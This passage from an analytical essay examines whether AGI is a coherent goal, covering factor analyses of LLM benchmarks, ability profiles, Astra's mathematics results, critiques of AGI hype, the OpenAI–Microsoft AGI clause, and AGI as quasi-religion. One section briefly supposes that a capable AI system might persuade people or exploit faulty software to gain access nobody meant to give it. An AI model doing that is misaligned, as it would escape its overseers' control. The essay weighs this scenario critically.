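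Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that one component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in human test results. The pattern is usually stronger in language models. An early study by Ilić and Gignac, reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), found a factor that contributed to every benchmark. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also report single dominant factors, and *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports one for creative tasks.

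| Study | Models | Tests | Variance due to the main factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About half |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | 81.5% |

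Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If abilities such as coding and mathematics were quite separate in these models, the second correlation should be much lower.

The largest study, *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard with six benchmarks. The researchers compared six possible structures for the scores and preferred one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. They also found a possible trade-off, in which some kinds of training that made models better at following instructions went with lower scores on the part of a reasoning benchmark that the general factor did not explain. This is a small piece of evidence for Alison Gopnik's view that abilities can interfere with each other.

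Some studies find more than one factor. A 2023 study of 29 models found three, as does the newest analysis, *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (September 2026), which labels them quantitative reasoning, procedural commonsense and resistance to common misconceptions. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements mainly to differences in the models tested and to benchmark sets that cover too little of what minds can do. The third factor in the September analysis, for example, depends mostly on one benchmark, TruthfulQA.

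### What the factor could be

A general factor in benchmark scores could have several causes besides a single underlying ability. One is that newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate in a sample that covers several years. Krakauer removed this trend by measuring how far each model scored above or below what was expected for its release date. The factor's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent, so the trend explains only part of the factor.

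Model size may also explain the general factor. Hardy and colleagues found that the factor rose steadily with a model's number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A larger network might do better at many unrelated things because it has room for more of them. Models also learn from much the same internet text, and many of those on the leaderboard are modified copies of a few originals, so they are less independent than 4,000 people would be.

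Developers' choices could have the same effect. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but companies pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Both worlds would produce similar scores. Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, much weaker component of the scores, on which Anthropic's Claude models scored high. These models were good at operating computers but less good at vision and advanced mathematics, which roughly matches what Anthropic had worked on.

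Blaise Agüera y Arcas's explanation is closer to the deep world. He told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, because predicting the next word of any text requires knowledge of its subject. He concedes that language is a separate faculty in humans, since people can lose it through brain damage and still play chess, but he thinks language models have no such separation.

Psychologists have never settled the equivalent question about people. Krakauer distinguishes the correlation between test scores, which is well established, from the claim that a single mental capacity causes it. Scores might correlate merely because each test draws on many small processes and the tests share some of them. The studies of language models therefore support Steven Pinker's comparison of general intelligence to horsepower, which is a useful summary but doesn't explain how the engine works. They neither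 establish nor rule out the single faculty that Shannon Vallor compares to phlogiston.

Krakauer also argues that the factor has weakened since reasoning models arrived in late 2024, and that AI is therefore not developing towards AGI. His evidence is thin. On four benchmarks, the factor's share fell from 92 per cent in the models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent in the latest group, but that group had only four models. When he added models one at a time to a single sample, the share stayed above 90 per cent.

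The conclusion would be doubtful even with better data, because a general factor describes differences between systems. If every model could do everything people can, all the scores would be near the top, and the factor could disappear when AGI arrived because there would be little variation left to analyse. Conversely, a group of weak models could have a very strong factor. Anyone who wants to know how much a system can do has to look at its scores on separate abilities.

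### A score for each ability

Hendrycks and colleagues take that approach, scoring systems in ten areas of ability worth up to ten points each. They adapted the tasks from tests that psychologists give to people, and anyone can check by hand whether a system can do them.

| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
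| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These were still the only scores on Hendrycks and colleagues' project website in August 2026, so the latest published total is about a year older than Astra. The team calls the profile "jagged". GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for long-term memory storage, which includes remembering a story or a user's preferences from an earlier session.

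Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten areas equally to reward breadth, but the total hides how much one gap can matter. A system with full marks in every area except long-term storage, where it scored zero, would get 90 per cent, yet it would start every working day remembering nothing it had learned on the job. Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 also show how much memory can affect performance, though Astra kept a record of the current game, not knowledge it could use in later ones.

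### Mathematics against everything else

GPT-5's ten points were for the mathematics an educated adult might know. AI has since gone far beyond that. In an interview with Epoch AI in early 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt suggested gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, as a good baseline for what models could do. By 1 August OpenAI had published solutions by its unreleased model Astra to ten research problems. It said nobody had made progress on the main result of any of them for at least a decade. Willison (2026) notes that each solution cost less than $2,000 at the prices of an existing model, but that OpenAI didn't disclose how many other problems it had tried without success. According to OpenAI's account in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people wrote up the arguments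 with Astra's help, and Astra then translated them into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

These results and the Navier–Stokes solution that followed in September are strong evidence of height, and of breadth within mathematics. They are weaker evidence of breadth outside mathematics, which is unusually well suited to machines because its problems can be stated completely in words and a computer can check the answers. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig put much the same two conditions on their claim in 2023.

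Astra's scores are lower in other kinds of work. The AGI Society lists 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which consists of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. OpenAI nevertheless advertised Astra as the world's best model for using computers. The lower scores show that Astra often fails at tasks that companies would like to automate. They don't by themselves show that it is worse than people at these tasks, because percentages from different benchmarks are not on a common scale.

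AI systems are also weak at judging research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better proposal in 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers had already scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the test used only pairs in which they strongly preferred one proposal. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with them 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for another human expert and 50 per cent for guessing.

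With only 92 pairs, luck could easily move a score by five percentage points, so the difference between Fable 5 and random guessing is just about large enough to take seriously. The test measures only agreement with experts' opinions, not whether the projects later succeeded.

Two early advocates of AGI think something more basic is missing. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet, and should learn and reason better than people after reading much less than they have. Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 only partly meets this standard. It learned the games in fewer moves than people, but only after an enormous amount of training, and its run in the standard harness cost about $26,000. ARC Prize estimates that a human brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of energy per game.

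Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra did only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first remark was about one person's use of one model, and it is hard to reconcile with the ten research problems that an early version of Astra had already solved. OpenAI says mathematicians had been stuck on those problems for at least a decade. The remark about creativity is harder to test. Demis Hassabis sets a similar standard in Kahn's report, saying that coming up with important conjectures is much harder than proving them, and people had posed the famous problems that AI solved in 2026.

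### Observations that would change the argument

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey in March 2025 in which 76 per cent of respondents thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. At the time, Sam Altman wrote that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view", and Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers regarded such claims as marketing. The survey predates the results of 2026, but those results do not prove the majority wrong, because developers have since changed much more than the size of their models, for example by training them to reason at length and to use tools. The respondents could have been right about scaling and still have underestimated how soon machines would gain their current abilities.

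Evidence can test only part of the specialisation argument. No observation could refute the claim that humans are not general if "general" means unlimited. But Goldfeder and colleagues also expect specialised systems to beat broad ones, and that can be tested. If broad models kept doing better at tasks the specialised systems were built for, such as predicting protein structures, that would be evidence against the prediction. OpenAI's ten mathematical results are already some evidence against it, because they came from an early version of Astra, a general-purpose model. A specialised system that found more proofs for the same money would support it.

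Van Rooij and colleagues predicted that success in simple situations would not carry over to complex ones. If error rates did not rise as tasks became longer and more varied, that prediction would be wrong about what machines can learn in practice, whatever their theorem implies about the worst case. Errors that kept multiplying despite much more computing power would support it. Landgrebe and Smith's argument is about natural environments, so the best evidence against it would be machines that worked in ordinary streets and homes for years with fewer serious accidents than people. The AGI Society's list of long-standing tests outside language includes comparisons by Waymo, the driverless-car company, of its crash rates with those of human drivers.

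Chen and colleagues allow general intelligence to have gaps, so a single failure of the kind Walsh expects would not refute them. Their view would suffer more if systems kept failing at a whole family of ordinary mental tasks after developers had tried hard to fix the problem. Long-term memory is a good ability to test, because Hassabis also lists it, along with continuous learning, among those that current systems lack. OpenAI's own charter sets a stricter test for Brockman's claim. If companies had full use of Astra and still needed people for most economically valuable work, AGI as the charter defines it would not have arrived.

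Epoch AI suggests a test of whether a single ability lies behind the general factor. Researchers would need a benchmark for a task so unusual that no developer had trained for it, and would check whether the models that lead on other benchmarks also lead on this one. If they didn't, the contingent explanation would become much more likely. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they cannot be sure which tasks are unusual for a model.

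## The argument that AGI is a bad goal for research, business and government

Someone could accept that machines will soon match people at most mental work and still think AGI is the wrong goal. In the 2025 position paper *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and fifteen colleagues argue that talk of AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals. They describe six ways this happens, which they call traps. They don't define AGI or try to prove it impossible.

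### Six traps

The *illusion of consensus* is the mistaken assumption that people who use the same word want the same thing. When Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang spoke of AGI's arrival in September 2026 without defining it, each listener could supply a different definition. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that people can dispute a word's meaning, but they see a problem when sharing the word hides the dispute. People also disagree about what privacy is, and some scholars think that disagreement helps the idea adapt to new technology.

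A vague goal also encourages bad science, because hardly any result can count against it. One team described its model's ability to link objects in a picture with their wider setting as evidence of "imagination", a word that usually refers to a human faculty. Researchers often try many things, find one that works, and write it up as if they had set out to test it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the problem *supercharging bad science*, and think AGI makes it worse because readers can't tell exactly what a paper is claiming.

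*Presuming value-neutrality* means treating a choice about values as a technical one. The paper's example is Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, where the choice of weights favours some abilities over others.

In a *goal lottery*, people adopt a goal because of luck or incentives instead of its merit. Researchers neglected neural networks for decades while companies invested in expert systems, which follow handwritten rules. Neural networks became popular again partly because chips that do many calculations at once happened to be widely available. Today, a top benchmark score brings money and reputation even if it is a poor guide to how a system performs in use. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are wary even of Chollet's ARC tests, because publicity has made them another score to compete for.

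*Generality debt* is similar to what programmers call "technical debt", the extra work that shortcuts in code create later. A developer who says that a system can do anything puts off deciding what it is for. The paper lists eight things researchers mean by generality, from the variety of tasks to how surprising people find the results. A system for "any environment" also has no standard operating conditions in which to test it, whereas the makers of a heart monitor can say exactly what it should do.

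*Normalised exclusion* means leaving out people who should help choose the goal. For example, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to define AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, although OpenAI's stated mission is to benefit all of humanity. The cost of computing power also excludes people, since even leading universities have only a fraction of what large companies use.

Most of these faults also occur in research on narrow AI. Engineers chase benchmark scores in translation and image recognition, for example. The paper cites no comparison between research that aims at AGI and research that doesn't, which would be needed to show that the goal makes the faults worse. Generality debt is the fault most closely connected to AGI, because only a system presented as general can incur it.

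Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their goals much more specifically, pursue many goals at once, and spread computing power more evenly among those goals. They also recommend letting more people help set the goals, including users, experts from other fields, data labelers, and people the technology affects.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the reply that AGI only needs a better definition. They credit Morris and colleagues with separating disagreements that others had treated as one. But they argue that people often want AGI as a goal to unite the field, which conflicts with pursuing many goals, and that no definition can remove the word's cultural associations. If the field must have one overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is at least as vague as AGI, and people who agree on the words could want very different things.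 Blili-Hamelin and colleagues hope democratic debate would settle what counts as a benefit, but researchers could use the same method to decide what to mean by AGI.

### Who gains from a vague goal

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that the vagueness of the term "AGI" is useful to the people who want to build it. They write that definitions tend to suit whoever proposes them, and that promises of future abundance help executives avoid accountability while they collect private and public money. They also think the promises affect policy. Their examples are Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States, and a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI that the House of Representatives passed in 2025.

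The Stargate example is convincing. Masayoshi Son, whose company SoftBank backs the project, said at the launch that AGI was coming "very, very soon". The evidence about the ban is weaker, because Hanna and Bender quote no legislator who gave AGI as a reason for it. Another of their examples, the governor of California's hope of using AI to reduce traffic and homelessness, concerns existing AI and shows that politicians can promise too much of a technology without mentioning AGI.

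The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, described AGI in 2025 as "the argument to end all other arguments". Its main example is Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who argued that people are not organised to solve climate change and should build more data centres despite the emissions, because AGI has the best chance of solving it.

This is an expected-value argument. If a project has a probability *p* of producing a benefit *B*, it is worth a cost *C* whenever *p* × *B* is greater than *C*. Someone who makes *B* large enough can justify any cost, even if *p* is tiny. But the same reasoning would justify unlimited spending on clean energy, so it can't show that data centres are the better choice. To show that, Schmidt would need to estimate how much AGI would reduce emissions and explain how it would do so. The AI Now Institute complains that earlier promoters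 of technical fixes at least had to explain how those fixes would work.

It also argues that talk of AGI makes technical staff the default experts on fields they don't know. For example, researchers announced in *Nature* that an automated laboratory had discovered more than forty new materials, and two materials chemists soon found systematic errors in the work. The errors are a good reason to consult chemists, but the laboratory was a specialised system, so the mistake didn't depend on AGI.

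The AI Now Institute argues that warnings about AGI have much the same effect as promises, because both portray AI as immensely powerful and so attract investment. It adds that they narrow public debate to whether to speed up or slow down. Experiments can test the separate question of whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, tries to explain why excitement about AGI has lasted so long. Ordinary hype concerns a particular product or breakthrough, and it fades when the results disappoint. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so nobody can check the promise now. The paper identifies nine kinds of uncertainty that keep it going. Four concern AGI itself:

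- what it is
- what people would use it for
- when it will arrive
- how it will make money

The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, international politics, human survival and ethics.

Venture capitalists, who fund young companies in the hope that a few will grow enormously, have an incentive to tolerate this uncertainty. If a fund invests equally in twenty companies and one returns fifty times the money put into it, the fund gets back two and a half times its total investment even if the other nineteen fail. Investors may therefore prefer a small chance of a very large return to a safer product with a limited market. A vague aim is also easier to revise after a failure than a narrow one, such as developing a new type of insulin.

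The account of investors is plausible, but Belsunces Gonçalves overstates how hard it is to check the promises. In 2011 Shane Legg estimated an even chance of AGI by 2028, and people will soon be able to compare that forecast with events if they agree on a definition. The theory of deep hype is hard to test, because it treats both hopeful and fearful statements about AGI as hype. Belsunces Gonçalves also calls AGI technically infeasible, citing sources that include Landgrebe and Smith, whose argument has serious gaps. Belsunces Gonçalves claims that deep hype often delivers no tangible progress, but the AI systems of 2026 have solved research problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for years.

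### Whether AGI is a milestone

In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil in May 2025, Princeton University computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that a declaration of AGI would have no implications for what businesses or governments should do. Their argument doesn't assume that progress is slow or imaginary. They contrast AGI with the Manhattan Project, in which the United States built the first nuclear weapons. Nobody could doubt that a bomb had exploded, and its use changed world politics at once. They expect that AGI's arrival will be open to doubt and won't have such immediate effects.

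Their main reason is that technology changes an economy only as people adopt it. Electricity and computers took decades to spread because companies had to reorganise work and train staff. Slow adoption can also delay development. In her conversation with Narayanan, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra sums up his view with the example of self-driving cars. Developers have to wait for failures the car can learn from, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime.

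Like Morris and colleagues, Kapoor and Narayanan object that whether a machine meets an economic definition such as OpenAI's depends partly on what people let it do. For example, a machine could not fully replace a medical researcher, because nobody should let it run large experiments on patients. A laboratory test of the machine therefore could not show that it meets the definition. The list of "economically valuable work" also changes, because once machines make a task cheap, the task loses much of its economic value and people move to other work.

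In discussing danger, Kapoor and Narayanan also distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is what people let it do, such as spending money or directing experiments. They conclude that people can stay in control of AI however capable it becomes. The distinction is useful, but the two are not independent, because a very capable system might persuade a person or exploit faulty software to gain access that nobody meant to give it. They say their longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, answers such objections, partly by pointing to commercial incentives against using AI without adequate oversight.

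Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems and progress speeds up, and they want early warning of it. But a machine could count as AGI without this ability, and a system that fell short of AGI might have it. New York University's *AGI's ETA* reports that Julian Togelius of NYU calls AGI a convenient fiction and worries more about people leaving so much thinking to AI that there is "very little room for human excellence". Tools that nobody calls AGI could also bring this about gradually.

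### What OpenAI's contract with Microsoft tied to AGI

When Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their essay, a declaration of AGI would have had serious consequences for at least two companies. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the AGI clause from that announcement to its apparent end.

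| Date of terms | How the companies would recognise AGI | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No detailed test published | Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology |
| 2023, reported in December 2024 | Systems able to earn early investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion in total | The same rights |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent expert panel verifies it | Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue |
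| April 2026 | No test in the published terms | Nothing in the published terms |

The profit test shows how much a working definition of AGI can differ from a public one. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by how well systems do valuable work. But a machine that did all such work better than people could fail the profit test if competition kept prices low, and a popular product with modest abilities could pass.

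The terms of October 2025 replaced the profit figure with expert judgement. Microsoft (2025) announced that its exclusive rights would last until AGI, and that an expert panel would have to confirm any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to models, including those developed after AGI, until 2032, but its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or sooner if the panel verified AGI. The fixed dates still limited how much the panel's decision could change.

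In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said that their contractual definition of AGI was unchanged. Two months later they announced new terms. According to Microsoft (2026), OpenAI will pay it a share of revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence is also no longer exclusive. Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied.

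Brockman's remarks about the arrival of AGI came five months after the published terms had stopped depending on it. A formal declaration a year earlier could have cost Microsoft a lot of money. The change in terms partly supports Kapoor and Narayanan, because two companies with strong reasons to define AGI carefully ended up using dates and sums of money instead. However, the companies gave simplicity and predictability as their reasons, and didn't say that the definition had failed.

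In its charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with another project, and start helping it, if that project shared its values, cared about safety and came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Euronews (2026) reports that OpenAI's principles of April 2026 no longer include this promise, although the charter was still on the company's website in August.

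In place of the old promise, Altman writes that OpenAI expects periods when it will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. The new statement doesn't specify what would trigger this cooperation, so outsiders would find it harder to say that OpenAI had broken it. The old promise was vague about which projects qualified, but it gave a probability and a period.

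In a blog post quoted by Euronews, Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things". He proposes sharing the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that he writes about giving people access to AI but doesn't present a market of competing suppliers as an alternative. OpenAI could therefore describe itself as spreading power while remaining a central supplier, a position convenient for the company in the way Hanna and Bender would expect.

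### Investment and ordinary demand

OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $300 billion. Belsunces Gonçalves notes that this money was explicitly meant to pay for AGI research. In early 2026 OpenAI raised another $110 billion at a valuation of $730 billion, including $50 billion from Amazon, which said it would pay $15 billion first and the rest "when certain conditions are met".

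Tom's Hardware's *Amazon invests $50 billion in OpenAI* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the conditions might be a public share sale or an as yet undefined "AGI milestone". Company filings only partly confirm this. GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works* found that either a public share sale or a "Mandatory Funding Event", whose definition is redacted in the filing, could oblige Amazon to buy the remaining shares. That event might be AGI, but it could equally be a sales target. Amazon can also buy the shares at any time.

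Much of the deal between Amazon and OpenAI makes sense without AGI. Amazon will get customised models for its products, and OpenAI will use two gigawatts of computing capacity on Amazon's chips to meet demand for its services. OpenAI also agreed to spend $100 billion more on Amazon's cloud over eight years. It had already promised to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft.

These purchases reflect what OpenAI expects to sell, which could be more than customers end up buying. Altman admits that the company buys "huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small", and says it does so because it believes in future prosperity. Some of the money also returns to OpenAI's investors. Amazon has invested in the company, as has the chipmaker Nvidia, which put in $30 billion, and both profit when OpenAI buys computing power. Demand from ordinary customers explains part of the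 spending and expectations explain the rest, but those expectations need not be about AGI. An investor could think that many companies will pay for better software.

### How governments speak of it

The AI Now Institute argues that a race to AGI gives governments an excuse to help companies and avoid dealing with today's harms. It says the Biden and Trump administrations both used investment and regulatory inaction to keep American companies ahead. Fear of China would explain much of this policy even if nobody had coined the term "AGI". But companies do use the term when they address governments. For example, OpenAI (2026) opens its public policy agenda with its mission to make AGI benefit everyone.

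On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a committee of MPs that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" and could soon improve itself "without human direction" (Self, *Burnham*, 2026). He wants countries to adopt the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He also wants the G20, a group of large economies, to reach a deal in 2027 (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

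This principle applies to a system whether or not anyone calls it AGI. Burnham also warns about self-improvement, the one development that Kapoor and Narayanan want to detect early. They would disagree with him about the tipping point, because they reject the idea that AI could reach a stage where people can no longer control it. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, is less confident. According to The Straits Times, it said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

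### The case for a broad goal

Defenders of AGI as a goal can point out that researchers have coordinated around large shared aims before, as in the Manhattan Project. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept in a footnote that strong agreement on a single goal may be crucial in some cases, such as the response to climate change. As a counterexample, the AI Now Institute cites the Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed at broad advances in AI. The American government spent a billion dollars on it in the 1980s, and it failed even by its own standards.

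AGI is more like the Strategic Computing Initiative in its breadth, and no single event, such as a bomb exploding, would show that it had been achieved. Even so, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have organised thousands of people around AGI for years, and their systems have improved greatly. This is good evidence that a vague goal need not prevent useful work, but weaker evidence that the goal helped, because the same people might have achieved as much by trying to build the most useful software they could.

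A second reply is that general methods have been successful. The computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that methods that use more computation eventually beat those that rely on built-in human knowledge. OpenAI's ten mathematical results of August 2026 fit this pattern, because they came from a general-purpose model. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could answer that neural networks survived only because a few researchers kept working on them through a long period of neglect, which is an argument for pursuing many approaches. AlphaFold shows that specialised systems can still be the right choice.

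However, a general method doesn't require a general goal. A company can train one broad model, give it many specific goals, such as finding faults in software or helping a doctor read scans, and test it on each. That would satisfy much of the demand for specific goals without giving up the approach that has worked. It would do less to satisfy the demand to spread computing power more widely, because the broadest models are also among the most expensive to train.

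Finally, a shared term can help governments prepare for systems that don't yet exist. Morris and colleagues compare their levels of AGI to the official levels of driving automation. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that such a standard could be tied openly to particular risks. Officials could then decide in advance which precautions to require at each level, even if they disagreed about where AGI began.

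Burnham's approach avoids that disagreement but raises a similar one. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in 2025 that AI already automated a significant part of AI research, so governments would have to decide how much of the work people must still direct. An agreement that bans loss of control also needs a way to detect when people are losing control, which requires measurements as specific as any that critics have demanded of AGI.

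## The hope of escaping human limits

Commercial interest helps explain why companies make grand promises about AGI, but not why so many people want those promises to come true. One argument is that people pursue AGI because they cannot accept that humans know little, make mistakes and die. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, gives a version of this argument in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*. He thinks the technology industry keeps repeating the patterns of religion because humans evolved those patterns to deal with anxiety about life, death and the future. He would rather people accepted that they are "human and mortal".

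The argument is about both what advocates of AGI want and why they want it. Their own writing is good evidence of what they want, but weaker evidence of their motives.

### What advocates promise

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, set out his hopes in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He dislikes the term AGI and writes instead about "powerful AI", a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks and can run as millions of copies. He hopes it will reduce disease, mental illness and poverty. Lockwood's *From Machines of Loving Grace* quotes his basic prediction that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. According to a summary of the essay in A-OK's *Dario Amodei*, this might double the human lifespan. Amodei also hopes biologists will solve everyday problems that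 people now regard as "immutable parts of the human condition".

In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman expects "new wonders" to arrive at an "immense" rate, perhaps including fast connections between brains and computers, and thinks some people will choose to "plug in". He went further in 2016, when he told *The New Yorker* that he would love the extreme version of merging with machines, in which "we get our brains uploaded into the cloud" (quoted in Torres, *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, 2026). But in May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them.

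Ray Kurzweil, a futurist who joined Google in 2012, made merging with AI the theme of his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*. In *Ray Kurzweil’s manifesto of technological utopia*, Sarosiek describes the book as a vision of humanity transcending its limits and criticises it for neglecting the social and ethical problems this would cause. Ben Goertzel, who promoted the term AGI, wrote in 2010 that future technology would give an indefinite lifespan to anyone who chose "to leave biology behind".

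These promises differ in how far they reject human limits. Amodei devotes much of his essay to limits that intelligence cannot overcome. He points out that cells grow at their own pace, so some experiments will always take time. Physicists with too little data might not do much better if they were superintelligent, and even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can now.

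People can also want to overcome a limit while admitting that it exists. Someone who wears glasses admits to having poor eyesight, and someone who builds a machine because human reasoning is unreliable admits that people make mistakes. The charge of denial fits better when someone expects to avoid death. Altman has acted on hopes of this kind. According to Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, he signed up with Nectome, a company that preserves brains hoping to upload them later, and gave $180 million to a start-up trying to prolong life.

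### Four hopes and their matching fears

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*. They sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a parallel fear.

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
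| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against people |

In each pair, the hope and the fear depend on who has control. A machine that does all the work, for example, offers ease to people who control what it produces and could make everyone else redundant. Cave and Dihal argue that these hopes and fears can influence how people develop and regulate AI even when they bear little relation to what the technology can do.

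Only the hope for immortality is directly about death. Ease, gratification and dominance would appeal to someone who never thought about dying, so fear of death explains at most part of AGI's appeal. But the survey covers what writers have imagined, and engineers may have different reasons for their work.

### Comparisons with religion and conspiracy theories

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared popular books about AI by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world in his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). In both he found people who feel trapped in a flawed world and expect a perfect one to replace it, where they will live in new and better bodies. In the books about AI, the new body is a machine or a simulation. Moravec imagined a "Mind Fire" of machine intelligence spreading through space, and Kurzweil wrote of the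 universe "waking up".

Later writers have extended the comparison. Meghan O'Gieblyn, who lost her Christian faith as a young woman, describes in *God in the Machine* (2017) how she was drawn to Kurzweil's promises. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) applies the comparison to public debate about AGI, with a section headed "The AGI Coming is Nigh!" Eschatology is the part of theology that deals with the end of the world.

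Some advocates make the comparison with religion themselves. Goertzel wrote that science would achieve "most of the promises of religions". Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, registered a church for the worship of an AI god, closed it in 2021 and announced a new version in 2023, which he said had a couple of thousand followers. Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon, told Epstein that he regards the resurrection of the dead as "the same thing" as the technological singularity, a point at which machines transform the world beyond recognition.

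These cases are memorable, but they are weak evidence about most people who work on AI. Epstein acknowledges that people in the industry don't usually see their conversations as theological, which he attributes to religion being "a dirty word in tech". This makes his claim hard to test, because he can count open worship as evidence for it and can also explain why most people don't worship. Amodei rejects the religious view outright. He dislikes AI leaders talking as if they were prophets, and thinks it is dangerous to see "practical technological goals in essentially religious terms".

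The resemblance to religion is also weaker evidence when the hope is ordinary. People who campaigned to eradicate smallpox contrasted a world of suffering with a better one to come, and they succeeded. Geraci's comparison is more informative about hopes of leaving the body and living forever, which have few precedents outside religion.

In *MIT Technology Review* in October 2025, Will Douglas Heaven called AGI the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time. He argued that belief in AGI, like belief in a conspiracy, is flexible enough to survive failed predictions and offers salvation to those who recognise a truth that others miss. He is right about the flexibility, since believers can change both the expected date and the definition of AGI. But conspiracy theories usually explain events by a secret plot, whereas AI companies announce their aim and sell the results. Particular forecasts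 about AI can also clearly fail, as sceptics' forecasts did when language models learned arithmetic.

### The ideologies behind the acronym TESCREAL

The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru attribute the pursuit of AGI to seven overlapping movements. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL from the movements' initials. The last column of this table gives the human limit, if any, that each movement hopes to overcome.

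| Movement | Main idea | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance themselves | Ageing, death, and weak minds and senses |
| Extropianism | People should settle space and create new kinds of mind | Having one planet and one kind of body |
| Singularitarianism | People will create superhuman intelligence fairly soon | The power of human thought |
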